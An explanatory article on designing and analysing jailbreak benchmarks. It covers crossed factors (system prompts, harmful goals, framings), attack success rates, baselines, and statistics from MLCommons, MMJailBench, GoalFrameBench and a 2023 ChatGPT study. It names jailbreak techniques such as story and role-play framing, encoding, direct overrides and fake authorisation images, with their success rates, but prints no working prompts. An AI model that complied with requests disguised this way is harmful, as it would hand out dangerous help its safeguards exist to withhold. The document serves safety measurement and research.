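# Jailbreak benchmark design: combining system prompts, user goals and scenarios, and what the success counts can show

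## What a jailbreak benchmark tests

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make an AI system produce something its safeguards would normally make it refuse. A jailbreak benchmark is a fixed set of such prompts, with rules for running them and scoring the answers. Developers run these benchmarks to check a model before release or to test a new defence, and researchers run them to compare attack methods. The result is usually a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). Its meaning depends on what the testers asked for, how they asked, what other instructions the model had, and what they counted as a success.

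The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classes a jailbreak as a "direct prompting attack", which means that the attacker is the system's user and works through the ordinary input. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the system later reads. Jailbreak benchmarks mostly cover direct attacks, and other tests cover indirect injection.

### From a prompt to a success rate

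A deployed chat model usually receives a system prompt before the user's message. The system prompt contains standing instructions from the company that made the model or the company that built the application. For example, the system prompt for an airline's booking assistant might include instructions to discuss only flights and to answer politely. The traveller's question is then the user message. Users typically do not see the system prompt and may not know that it exists.

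The two kinds of text also differ in authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions in a chain of command. Root rules, which no message can override, come first, followed by system messages, developer messages and user messages. Only OpenAI writes "system" messages, so the airline's instructions would be a "developer" message, but both fit NIST's definition of a system prompt. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb, where the hard safety boundaries should take precedence. A permissive system prompt should make no difference for such goals, and a benchmark can check whether it does.

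System prompts change how models behave. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models on the same requests under different system prompts. Every model was more inclined to refuse when the system prompt stressed refusing harmful requests than when it stressed answering directly, although three of the 13 were given only about 30 requests each. An ASR reported without its system prompt is therefore incomplete, and "target model" is best taken to mean the AI system under test, including its settings.

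A benchmark run starts from a user goal, the harmful outcome that a test prompt asks for. The tester may state the goal plainly or rework it into an attack, and then sends it to the target model and saves the response. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another AI model, decides whether that response counts as a success for the attacker. In the formal account by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the judge assesses the response against the original harmful request and not against the reworked version. This matters when an attack hides the request in a story: a harmless story would satisfy the prompt as written, but it would not give the attacker what he wanted. In its simplest form the rate is then

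ASR = (responses that the judge counts as successes) ÷ (responses tested)

though some studies count prompts or goals instead of responses.

For the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) selected 264 plainly worded harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 hazard categories such as violent crime and privacy. They sent each request unaltered to eight open-weight systems, then applied known jailbreak techniques to the same requests and sent the altered versions under the same generation settings. An automated judge rated whether each response treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave usable help, and fixed rules turned those ratings into a verdict of violating or non-violating. Responses were violating 11.08% of the time for the plain requests and 18.65% for the attacks. The judge made many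 mistakes, both missing violations and flagging non-violating responses, so neither figure is precise.

The 11.08% is the baseline, which is the result for the same goals asked plainly, without an attack. Leaving it out can make an attack look much more effective than it is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to three small open-weight models without an attack. One of their judges counted 12 successes for Vicuna-7B, a model from 2023, and none for the other two. Some of the successes credited to an attack on Vicuna might therefore have happened anyway.

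### Why designers cross the factors

Many collections of jailbreak prompts are just lists of prompts that worked or might work, each combining a goal with a way of presenting it. Such a list is fine for trying things out, but it is poor for explaining why a prompt succeeded.

Suppose a list has 40 prompts. Twenty wrap a fairly mild request in a fictional story, and 12 of them succeed (60%). The other 20 claim a professional purpose for a severe request, and 4 of them succeed (20%). These results can't show whether fiction is the stronger framing, because the model may refuse severe requests more often regardless of framing. If the tester also ran the two groups under different system prompts, those could explain the difference too. Adding more prompts built in the same way would not help, since the goal and the framing would still change together.

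The remedy comes from the general theory of experiments. A factor is something the designer varies on purpose, such as the system prompt, and a level is one of its values, such as a particular system prompt. A full factorial design "crosses" the factors, which means it contains every combination of their levels.

Take a benchmark with three factors:

- 5 system prompts, SP-1 to SP-5;
- 20 user goals, G-01 to G-20;
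- 4 scenarios, A to D, a scenario being the situation or framing in which the prompt presents the goal.

Let scenario A be the plain request with no framing, so that the set contains its own baseline, and let B be a fictional story, C a claimed professional purpose and D a form to fill in. Crossing the three factors gives 5 × 20 × 4 = 400 prompts. Each is a full input, made up of a system prompt and a user message. With the prompts numbered in order, a small part of the grid looks like this:

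| System prompt | User goal | A: plain | B: story | C: profession | D: form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-1 | G-01 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| SP-1 | G-02 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| SP-2 | G-01 | 81 | 82 | 83 | 84 |
| SP-2 | G-02 | 85 | 86 | 87 | 88 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … |
| SP-5 | G-20 | 397 | 398 | 399 | 400 |

Prompts 1 and 2 differ only in the scenario, prompts 2 and 82 only in the system prompt, and prompts 2 and 6 only in the user's goal. The full grid uses the same 100 pairs of system prompt and goal for the story framing as for the plain request, so if the story framing succeeds more often, easier goals can't be the reason.

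The tester then sends all 400 prompts to 3 target models and collects 5 responses to each prompt from each model, because most chat models generate text partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and comply the next time. The total is 400 × 3 × 5 = 6,000 responses.

A cell is one combination of factor levels, so its size depends on which factors are considered. If the factors are system prompt, goal and scenario, there are 400 cells of 15 responses, five from each model. Leaving out the goal gives 20 cells of 300 responses. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, also treats the model as a factor. In its test of four alternative system-prompt conditions, one of which had no system prompt, each cell held five responses from one model to one prompt under one condition.

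Researchers have crossed different kinds of factors. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) crosses a two-level system prompt with four on-off features of the user's phrasing, which gives 32 versions of every task. Gupta and Tanwisuth crossed eight families of system prompt with three degrees of clarity, and wrote three variants for each combination. The variants help because, if only one text represents "a strict system prompt", any effect might come from the strictness or from incidental details of that text's wording.

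The goal itself can also be split into parts. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) divided harmful requests into a topic, a requested operation and a detail that makes the request specific, then neutralised or removed the parts in every combination to produce eight versions of each request. Only 147 of its 296 requests had three separable parts. The versions also have different goals by design, whereas a benchmark of framings has to keep the goal constant while changing its presentation.

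An experiment from outside jailbreaking shows why a benchmark should test every combination of conditions. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) put either harmful or safe text into a model's prompt, framed it either neutrally or as something to imitate, and measured how often the model then gave misaligned answers. With sports-related text, the harmful version produced misaligned answers 1.6% of the time under the neutral framing and 53.9% under the imitation framing. The safe version produced 0.0% under both. From the 53.9% result alone, a reader could have attributed the misaligned answers to either the harmful text or the imitation framing. The four results together show that the high rate required both.

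### Three uses of a benchmark

The 6,000 responses in the example could serve at least three purposes, and one may require much more evidence than another.

The least demanding purpose is to find out whether a failure exists, which a single confirmed case can establish. If the second target model gives real help with goal G-07 under SP-3 and scenario C even once, then that model can fail in that way, whatever the other 5,999 responses contain. The tester needs a complete record (the exact input, the response, the model version and the settings) and a careful reader to confirm that the response contains the harmful help, since automated judges make mistakes. Red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws, traditionally aimed at findings of this kind. But as Nguyen and colleagues point out, one success does not show how consistently an attack works or how much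 effort it takes. Failing to find a success is even weaker evidence, because a model that refuses fifteen times in a cell might still comply on the sixteenth attempt, or under a fifth scenario that nobody wrote.

A developer who already knows that a model can fail will want to know where the failures concentrate, perhaps in one kind of goal, framing or system prompt. This requires comparing results across combinations of these factors. The conditions must be alike in everything except the factor of interest, each category needs several goals so that one odd request does not stand for the whole category, and the benchmark needs a baseline of plain requests. The MLCommons results show why the baseline matters. On plain requests, violent crime had the lowest rate of violating responses, at 1.56%, and sexual content the highest, at 20.31%. Under attack, the rates were 16.67% and 17.67%, so the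 gap shrank from about 19 percentage points to 1. Results also varied by type of attack, with role-play and template attacks producing violating responses 35.7% of the time, and encoding tricks, direct overrides and small perturbations of the text between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

Some of these figures are based on very little data. If each of the eight systems answered each of the 24 violent-crime requests once, the baseline figure of 1.56% represents three responses out of 192. Maple and colleagues did not publish hazard-level results for individual systems, partly because they could not yet calculate margins of error that accounted for the judge's mistakes.

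The most demanding use of success rates is to compare them and draw a general conclusion, for example that one model is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team that tests two jailbreak methods on one system and gets rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The first method had the higher rate in this test, but the claim that it is better also covers prompts the team did not try, and it assumes that the rate captures what "better" means. Such a claim compares two estimands, the underlying quantities that the reported rates are meant to estimate. To support it, the team would need prompts with a known relation to the wider set they care about, an allowance for chance, and a judge accurate enough for the purpose. Above all, the two rates would have to estimate comparable quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues draw a parallel with medicine,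 where no one would accept that a new treatment is superior because its two-year survival rate exceeds the old treatment's three-year rate, however many patients took part.

In an earlier version of the MLCommons benchmark, attacks lowered the share of safe responses by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.57 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against concluding from these figures that models had become much harder to jailbreak, because the systems tested, the requests, the attacks and the judge had all changed between the two releases.

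## How the combinations are built and counted

A designer has to choose the systems, requests, attacks and judge before sending any prompts. Most teams follow roughly the same order: they choose the factors, write and screen the levels of each factor, combine them into prompts, discard the broken ones, add a baseline, hold the model settings constant and log every run.

### From factors to finished prompts

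Factors are useful only if they can vary separately. MLCommons separates the hazard (the harm a request seeks) from the attack (the technique meant to get the request past the safeguards), so any attack can be combined with any hazard. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) describe the method behind the benchmark and require each attack prompt to belong to exactly one category in a tree of techniques. Without that rule, a prompt that mixes role-play with encoded text could count under either category, and two teams could report different success rates for role-play from identical responses.

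The next step is to write and check the levels. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew the harmful goals in *MMJailBench*, a benchmark for models that accept images as well as text, from existing benchmarks and AI companies' usage policies. They ran the goals through a sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. They then read the most similar pairs and removed near-duplicates, which would have raised the count of goals without adding much evidence.

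Researchers commonly combine a goal with a framing in one of two ways. One is to put the goal into a template, a fixed text with a slot for it. Wang and colleagues used six templates. Templates are easy to compare because every goal gets the same surrounding words, but some goals fit the slot badly. The other way is to have a language model rewrite the goal in the new framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to do this and make a prompt collection called GoalFrameBench.

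Rewritten prompts can read more naturally, but the rewriting may change the goal. In one published GoalFrameBench example, the goal is a guide to cheating in online exams, but the film-script version adds hacking to get the exam content. A model that refuses the film script might be refusing because of the hacking, which was not part of the original goal.

Some combinations are broken, for instance because an encoding loses half the request. MLCommons replaces these prompts with valid ones from another attack in the same category. This keeps up the total number of prompts, but the attacks within a category may no longer cover the same requests. Designers sometimes also drop combinations that are intact but implausible, which leaves the grid of combinations incomplete.

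The baseline needs the same goals, system prompts and generation settings as the attacks. Models used to build the prompts should not be tested. MLCommons has a rule to this effect, because prompts optimised against one model may put that model at an unfair disadvantage. Wang and colleagues, however, included among their 16 target models both Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which wrote the descriptions for their images, and GPT-5, which judged the responses. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-5, at 2.17%. That figure may well be right, since GPT-5's verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts, but a judge that was not also a target would have removed the doubt.

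Every response needs its own row in a log, with the goal, the level of each factor, the exact input, the model version, the settings, the date and the repeat number. Failed calls need rows too, because without them nobody can later work out how many responses a rate is based on.

### Counting the responses

When every combination runs, the count is a product:

attacked responses = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₖ × models × repeats

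total responses = attacked responses + baseline runs

Each L is the number of levels of one prompt factor. The goals are one of these factors, and the attack levels do not include the plain request.

In the example of 5 system prompts, 20 goals and 4 scenarios, one scenario was the plain request and the other three were attacks. The attacks produce 5 system prompts × 20 goals × 3 scenarios × 3 models × 5 repeats = 4,500 responses. The plain request produces 5 system prompts × 20 goals × 3 models × 5 repeats = 1,500 baseline responses, which brings the total to the 6,000 given earlier. Adding a separate baseline to that total would count the plain requests twice.

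The number of responses may differ from the number of possible combinations. Maple and colleagues had people label 859 responses to check their automated judge. These came from 15 seed prompts, 10 attacks and 12 systems, which would have produced 1,800 responses if every combination had been used.

### The MLCommons grid

The user goals in the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 are 264 plain requests, which MLCommons calls seed prompts. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 public practice prompts from AILuminate, the consortium's general safety benchmark. They ran these on 12 systems, and an automated judge marked each response safe or unsafe. Among the prompts in each hazard that drew at least two unsafe responses, they kept the 75 with the most safe responses. Two people then picked 24 of the 75, preferring short, direct requests with a clear harmful aim that different attacks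 could transform cleanly.

The two-part screen is sensible because two unsafe responses suggest that a request can draw harmful content from more than one model, while many safe responses mean that there are working safeguards for an attack to defeat.

The attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families of attack, divided into eight categories and 17 narrower mechanisms. The benchmark uses 12 attacks, with at least one from each category. Most attacks have adjustable settings. The team tried a range of documented settings on about 15 development prompts, which it kept out of the final test, and sent the resulting attack prompts to three models. It then chose the settings with the highest success rates. The benchmark therefore tests strong versions of known attacks, and typical versions might do worse.

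The analysis leaves out one of the 12 attacks because the judge could not handle it properly. That attack was the only one in the "content framing and deception" category, so the results cover seven of the eight categories.

The team chose the target models by recent download counts on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-weight models, and took at most one model per company in each of two size classes. Ten models qualified, but two became unavailable on the hosting service. That left three smaller models, which the benchmark calls "accessible", and five larger ones.

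The nominal counts are then:

- attacked: 11 hazards × 24 seeds × 11 attacks × 8 models = 23,232
- plain: 11 hazards × 24 seeds × 8 models = 2,112

Maple and colleagues do not publish a total to compare with these figures, and they withhold the list of which attacks went with which seeds to stop developers from training against the test. The published percentages still allow a partial check. One plain response per seed and model would give 192 responses per hazard, and all 11 baseline rates correspond to whole numbers out of 192. Those numbers add up to 234 out of 2,112, which is exactly the published overall rate, so the baseline almost certainly has the nominal size.

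The published rates fit the design less well for the attacked responses. Each hazard should have 24 × 11 × 8 = 2,112 of them. (This equals the baseline total only because there happen to be 11 hazards and 11 analysed attacks.) Five of the 11 attacked rates do not match any whole number of responses out of 2,112. The rate for child sexual exploitation, for example, is 14.78%, but 312 out of 2,112 is 14.77% and 313 is 14.82%. One to three missing responses in each of these five hazards would be enough to produce the published rates, and unequal weighting might be too. The total of 23,232 is best read as the number of responses the design called for, and the number analysed was probably a little lower.

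### The Resilience Gap

The judge applies the same AILuminate safety standard to the plain and the attacked responses, and from the two sets of verdicts Maple and colleagues calculate the Resilience Gap:

RG = NVR(baseline) − NVR(attack)

The non-violating response rate (NVR) is the share of responses that do not break the standard. Over the whole benchmark, it fell from 88.92% without attacks to 81.35% with them, the drop of 7.57 points mentioned earlier. Subtracting the violating rate without attacks from the rate with attacks gives the same gap. A positive gap means the attacks made a model less safe.

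The results by hazard are below. The published rates imply the counts in the second column, and small differences in the last column are due to rounding.

| Hazard | Violating plain responses, of 192 | Plain (%) | Attacked (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 3 | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 7 | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 10 | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
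| Sex-related crimes | 14 | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 17 | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 22 | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
| Intellectual property | 27 | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 27 | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 34 | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 34 | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 39 | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

Hazards with low baselines tend to have large gaps. Maple and colleagues attribute this to models refusing these requests most reliably when asked plainly, which gives the attacks more refusals to undo. The gap is also a simple difference, so a high baseline leaves less room for an increase.

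The gap differed sharply between the smaller and larger models. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, or about 63 points in total. If the overall average weights every model equally, all eight gaps sum to about 61 points, so the five larger models must average close to zero. GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, while Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer violating responses under attack than to the plain requests.

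With so few models, the comparison between small and large models also depends on the cutoff, which is 31 billion parameters. The benchmark counts Gemma 4 31B as large. If it had counted that model as small, the mean gap for small models would have been below 16 points.

A negative gap can have causes other than robustness. The model may have failed to understand a disguised request and so given a harmless answer. The judge may have failed to understand a disguised response. Or the model may have recognised a known jailbreak format and refused because of it, whatever the request inside. Maple and colleagues cannot yet tell these explanations apart, and with only 264 plain responses per model, a small negative gap could be due to chance. They suggest testing separately for refusals triggered by the jailbreak format. One way would be to put harmless requests in the same formats, since a model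 that refused those too would be reacting to the format.

### What choosing the seeds does to the figures

The seed screen selected the 264 requests using earlier models' responses, so they are not a random sample of harmful requests, as Maple and colleagues acknowledge. It excluded requests that all 12 screening systems handled safely and gave low ranks to those that most systems answered unsafely. The baseline of 11.08% therefore describes requests that most models handle safely and a few do not, and it is a poor estimate of how often these models give violating responses to harmful requests in general.

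Seeds selected this way also tend to produce fewer unsafe responses when retested. Every seed had at least two unsafe verdicts out of 12 in screening, a rate of 16.7% or more, but the same seeds had an unsafe rate of 11.08% in the benchmark. The models differed, which may explain the whole drop. But some seeds probably qualified because of an unusual response or a mistake by the judge, and those would look safer the second time. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, a request that all 12 systems handle safely would still have about a 12% chance of being flagged at least twice. It would then rank near the top of the list, because its other responses were all marked safe. MLCommons was right to collect fresh baseline responses rather than reuse the screening results.

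The screen's effect on the Resilience Gap is less clear. Under attack, systems might have complied with some of the requests they had all refused, which would have made the gap larger, but they might still have refused others. Preferring short, easily transformed requests and choosing the strongest attack settings probably both raised the attacked rate. The size of the gap therefore applies to this selected set of requests and may not hold for other sets.

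The tuning causes a more specific problem for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo, which is both one of the eight target models and one of the three models the team used to choose attack settings. A version of it also helped generate the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues noticed this second overlap after running the test, kept both the model and the attack, and warned that the model's gap may be too high.

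They also calculate an upper limit on how much that one attack could have raised the model's violating rate. If R is the model's violating rate over 11 attacks of equal size and r is its rate on the affected attack, the rate without that attack would be (11R − r)/10, which is lower than R by (r − R)/10. Since r cannot exceed 1, the reduction is at most (1 − R)/10. If R were 0.40, that would be 6 percentage points. The reduction would not change the model's overall grade, but the limit does not cover the effect of choosing the settings of the other ten attacks partly on the same model.

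### Other ways to divide up a prompt

MLCommons varies the request and the attack. MMJailBench, by Wang and colleagues, divides the presentation of a request more finely. It crosses 272 harmful goals with six text framings, five types of accompanying image and two "instruction carriers" (ordinary text or words inside an image). The framings include a fictional story, an academic analysis and a structured form to complete, and the images include an identity card and an authorisation document. This gives 272 × 6 × 5 × 2 = 16,320 prompts. With one response to each prompt from each of 16 models, the total is 261,120 responses, which matches the published figure.

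Each goal appears in 60 versions. The goals fall into nine domains, which range from 17 goals for sexual content to 48 for violence and physical harm. A simple average over all responses therefore gives violence nearly three times the weight of sexual content. Wang and colleagues use the word "scenario" differently, both for 18 finer categories of harm and for one type of image that shows a work setting.

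The carrier factor shows how a change of level can alter more than the designer intended. Instructions in ordinary text succeeded 50.70% of the time and instructions inside images 40.59%. The models also misread or misunderstood more of the image versions, 4.14% against 0.37%, and a model that cannot read a harmful request will not carry it out. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated a conditional rate:

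conditional rate = successes ÷ (responses − misunderstood inputs)

On this measure the rates are 50.89% for text and 42.34% for images. Misreading explains only a small part of the difference.

MMJailBench has no plain request among its six framings, so its results can show that one framing succeeds more often than another, but not how much any of them adds to a plain request. Wang and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for the images, in a separate test. The success rate was 34.77% with no image, 36.96% with a blank one and 47.73% with an authorisation document, so most of the increase came from what the document showed and little from the presence of a picture. A seventh framing with no added text would have allowed the same comparison for the wording, but would have required 2,720 more prompts per model.

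Farzam and colleagues built GoalFrameBench to train a jailbreak detector that could distinguish what a prompt asks for (its goal) from how it asks (its framing). They needed many pairs of prompts that share one of these and differ in the other, so they took existing jailbreak prompts and benign ones and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each in two ways, changing only the goal or only the framing. This gave 5,286 prompts, including the originals. Adding each goal in plain words, which they call the "null framing", brought the total to 6,269.

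By subtraction, there are 983 plain prompts. If each represents one goal, a goal has between five and six framed versions on average. The collection yields 86,824 matched pairs with the same goal and 89,419 with the same framing, but it is far from covering every combination of goal and framing. Crossing 983 goals with just 100 framings would take 98,300 prompts. Farzam and colleagues also doubt that full crossing would work, because a fluent prompt needs a framing that suits its goal, and not every framing suits every goal. The missing combinations do no harm when training a detector, but they would make it hard to compare average success rates for two framings, since each framing comes with its own set of goals.

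### A grid from 2023

Multiplying the levels of the factors was already an established way to build these tests in 2023. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, collected 78 jailbreak prompts from a public website and tested them on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. Each jailbreak prompt was a template with a slot for a question. The multiplication was:

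5 questions × 8 "scenarios" × 78 jailbreak prompts × 5 rounds × 2 models = 31,200 responses

A scenario here is a category of content that OpenAI's usage policy disallowed, such as illegal activities or adult content. The eight scenarios, with five questions each, make 40 user goals. The templates provided the framing, and the five rounds repeated the same prompt.

Liu and colleagues also labelled the templates afterwards with ten patterns, such as role-play, translation and program execution, but did not cross these patterns as factors. One template could belong to several patterns, and 97.44% of the templates involved some kind of pretending. Some patterns had very few examples. Translation had 25 attempts in each content category, the number a single template produces on one model with five questions and five rounds. Its 89.5% success rate may reflect that template more than translation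 as a technique.

As a baseline, the team asked GPT-4 each of the 40 questions five times without a jailbreak prompt. In the fraud category, none of the 25 baseline attempts succeeded, compared with 1,491 of 1,950 (76.46%) with a jailbreak prompt. In the political campaigning and high-risk government decisions categories, every attempt succeeded with or without a jailbreak prompt. The models did not restrict those topics, so a quarter of the grid could not measure jailbreaking.

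Readers can also check the overall rates against the published counts for each category. For 15,600 attempts on each model, the paper's table lists 11,638 successes for GPT-4 (74.6%) and 13,603 for GPT-3.5-Turbo (87.2%). The 87.20% average reported for GPT-4 in the paper's text therefore seems to be GPT-3.5-Turbo's figure. Without the two unrestricted categories, GPT-4's rate is 66.1% (7,738 out of 11,700).

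## What crossing the factors reveals

An overall success rate, such as GPT-4's 74.6% in the 2023 grid, averages over every goal and framing in the test. If the designer crossed the factors, an analyst can also measure how much each factor changed the success rate and whether its effect depended on the levels of the others.

### A model of success

The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 20% means odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Their logarithm can take any value, so the model can add up the effects of several factors without predicting a success rate below 0% or above 100%.

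For one target model, let p be the probability that a response succeeds under system prompt s, with goal g and scenario c. The full model is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = μ + α(s) + β(g) + γ(c) + αβ(s,g) + αγ(s,c) + βγ(g,c) + αβγ(s,g,c)

Each pair or triple of Greek letters, such as αβ, is the name of one term and not a multiplication.

- μ is the average log odds over the whole grid.
- α(s), β(g) and γ(c) are the main effects. α(s) is the average rise or fall in log odds under system prompt s, β(g) is high for a goal that the target model readily helps with, and γ(c) is high for a scenario that works well in general.
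- αβ(s,g) is the interaction between system prompt and goal. A system prompt for a chemistry tutor might raise success for chemical goals and for no others.
- αγ(s,c) is the interaction between system prompt and scenario. It is positive if a fictional story works better under SP-3 than the separate averages for stories and for SP-3 would predict.
- βγ(g,c) is the interaction between goal and scenario. A form to fill in may suit a fraud goal better than a harassment goal.
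- αβγ(s,g,c) is whatever remains in a particular combination after all the simpler terms.

The terms of each kind average to zero over the levels of each factor, so each term is a departure from what the simpler terms predict. In the grid of 5 system prompts, 20 goals and 4 scenarios, the model has 1 + (4 + 19 + 3) + (76 + 12 + 57) + 228 = 400 separate numbers to estimate, one per cell. Five responses per cell are too few to estimate all of these reliably. If all five fail, for instance, the estimated log odds for that cell are minus infinity. Analysts therefore tend to leave out the three-way terms and often some two-way terms, which assumes that those interactions are zero.

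### Crossed and nested factors

In a balanced grid, every scenario meets the same system prompts and the same goals equally often. When an analyst averages the log odds over all the cells with scenario B, the terms for system prompts, goals and interactions average to zero, and the same happens for scenario A. This leaves

average(B) − average(A) = [μ + γ(B)] − [μ + γ(A)] = γ(B) − γ(A)

If the stories had gone mainly to easy goals, the β terms would not have cancelled.

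Nesting is the opposite of crossing. A scenario is nested in a goal when the designer wrote it for that goal and used it with no other. With one such scenario per goal, β(g) and γ(c) always appear as a sum. An easy goal with a useless scenario could give the same results as a hard goal with an effective one, and we couldn't distinguish the two cases however many times we repeated the test.

Writing several scenarios for each goal helps only partly. Suppose each of the 20 goals has a plain request and three attack scenarios of its own. The test then gives 60 comparisons with the plain request, which show whether each scenario worked on its own goal but not whether it would have worked on another. The crossed grid also gives 60 comparisons, but these can be separated into 3 average scenario effects and 57 numbers for how those effects vary between goals.

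Some designs mix crossing and nesting. When a language model writes a new story for every goal, as in GoalFrameBench, the category "story" is crossed with the goals, but each individual story is nested in one goal. The average effect is therefore the effect of stories written by that model, not of any text that a tester could reuse.

### An interaction depends on its scale

Suppose a story framing raises the success rate from 1% to 5% under one system prompt and from 40% to 60% under another.

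| System prompt | Plain request | Story | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-1 | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5.21 |
| SP-2 | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 2.25 |

The odds ratio is the odds with the story divided by the odds without it. It is (5/95) ÷ (1/99) = 5.21 under SP-1 and (60/40) ÷ (40/60) = 2.25 under SP-2. The story therefore has a larger effect under SP-1 when measured in odds, even though its effect in percentage points is larger under SP-2. Because both comparisons are correct, anyone claiming an interaction has to say which scale they used.

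With no interaction, the story would have the same effect under every system prompt. Adding 4 percentage points would have raised the rate under SP-2 from 40% to 44%, while multiplying the odds by 5.21 would have raised it to 77.6%. Any rate between 44% and 77.6% is therefore a positive interaction in percentage points and a negative one in odds.

Percentage points are the natural choice for estimating how many more harmful responses to expect, which here is 40 per thousand attempts under SP-1 and 200 under SP-2. Odds ratios make it easier to compare effects at very low and very high rates, where there is little room for a change in points. But if the framing raises success under one system prompt and lowers it under another, the effects go in opposite directions on both scales, so such a reversal is the safest evidence of interaction.

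The scale also affects averages. The two effects average 12 percentage points, which is also the difference between the average rates, 20.5% and 32.5%. The odds ratio between those average rates, however, is 1.87, which is lower than the ratio under either system prompt. An odds ratio from pooled counts can therefore differ from one from a regression that adjusts for the system prompt, even in a perfectly balanced grid.

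Chance also produces apparent interactions, because every cell's measured rate is a little too high or too low. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026), a study of systems that route each request to one of several models, estimates this effect by simulating results from a logistic model with main effects only, using the real number of responses in each cell. For 19 models and 16 attack categories from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, interaction made up 0.185 of the variance in the real data and about 0.065 in the simulations. For 43 models and 44 categories from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals, the shares were 0.203 in the real data and 0.162 to 0.176 in the simulations, so about 84% of the apparent interaction was noise.

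Counting how often two models swap rank from one attack to another is even less reliable. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated models that were equally vulnerable to each of 16 attacks, and in 99.2% of pairs each model still did better than the other on at least one attack. The figure in the real data was 43.8%, so these reversals alone are not evidence of an interaction.

### Opposite effects in one grid

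*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) crossed six models with four safety benchmarks and four deployment set-ups, and its results show how main effects and interactions can lead to different conclusions. The benchmarks measure bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated views) and the ability to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. None measures resistance to jailbreaks. The rates below are shares of safe responses, so higher is better.

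The set-ups, which Gringras calls scaffolds, differ in the software around the model:

- In the direct set-up, the model gets the question and answers it.
- In ReAct, it can reason in steps and use simple tools.
- In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

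The benchmarks have 2,617 items in total, so the full grid came to 6 × 4 × 2,617 = 62,808 runs. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because the wrong version of a model had answered, and analysed the remaining 60,112.

Benchmark choice explained 15.1% of the variance in outcomes, and set-up explained only 0.5%. Each item was tested with every model and set-up but belongs to only one benchmark, so the 15.1% mixes the effects of the property a benchmark tests, the difficulty of its items and the way it scores them.

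The set-up can matter even if its share of the variance is only 0.5%. Pooled over models and benchmarks, the safe rate was 75.9% with direct calls, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent set-up and 68.6% with map-reduce. The variance of these four rates is about 0.0009, while a yes-or-no outcome with the same average has a variance of about 0.19. The ratio is roughly 0.4%, close to the published share. A fall of 7.3 points in one of the four set-ups thus accounts for less than 1% of the variance, because most of the variation in single yes-or-no outcomes comes from other sources.

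Gringras fitted a logistic model with main effects only. After adjusting for model and benchmark, the odds ratio for a safe response was 0.64 for map-reduce compared with direct calls, while the pooled rates give 0.69. The worked example produced the same kind of gap. Separate tests showed clearly that the effect of the set-up differed between models and between benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the safe rate by 19.3 points on the truthfulness benchmark and by about 8 on the bias benchmark, but raised it by 8.4 points on the refusal benchmark. The pooled rate fell by 7.3 points, a figure that gives more weight to benchmarks with more items. With equal weights, the fall would be about 5 points.

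On the sycophancy benchmark, the pooled change was close to zero, but two models showed large changes in opposite directions on the same items.

| Model | Direct (%) | Map-reduce (%) | Change (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6 | 30.4 | −4.2 | 0.83 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2 | 33.4 | +1.2 | 1.06 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5 | 45.8 | +3.3 | 1.14 |
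| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 | 3.43 |
| All five | 33.8 | 34.2 | +0.4 | 1.02 |

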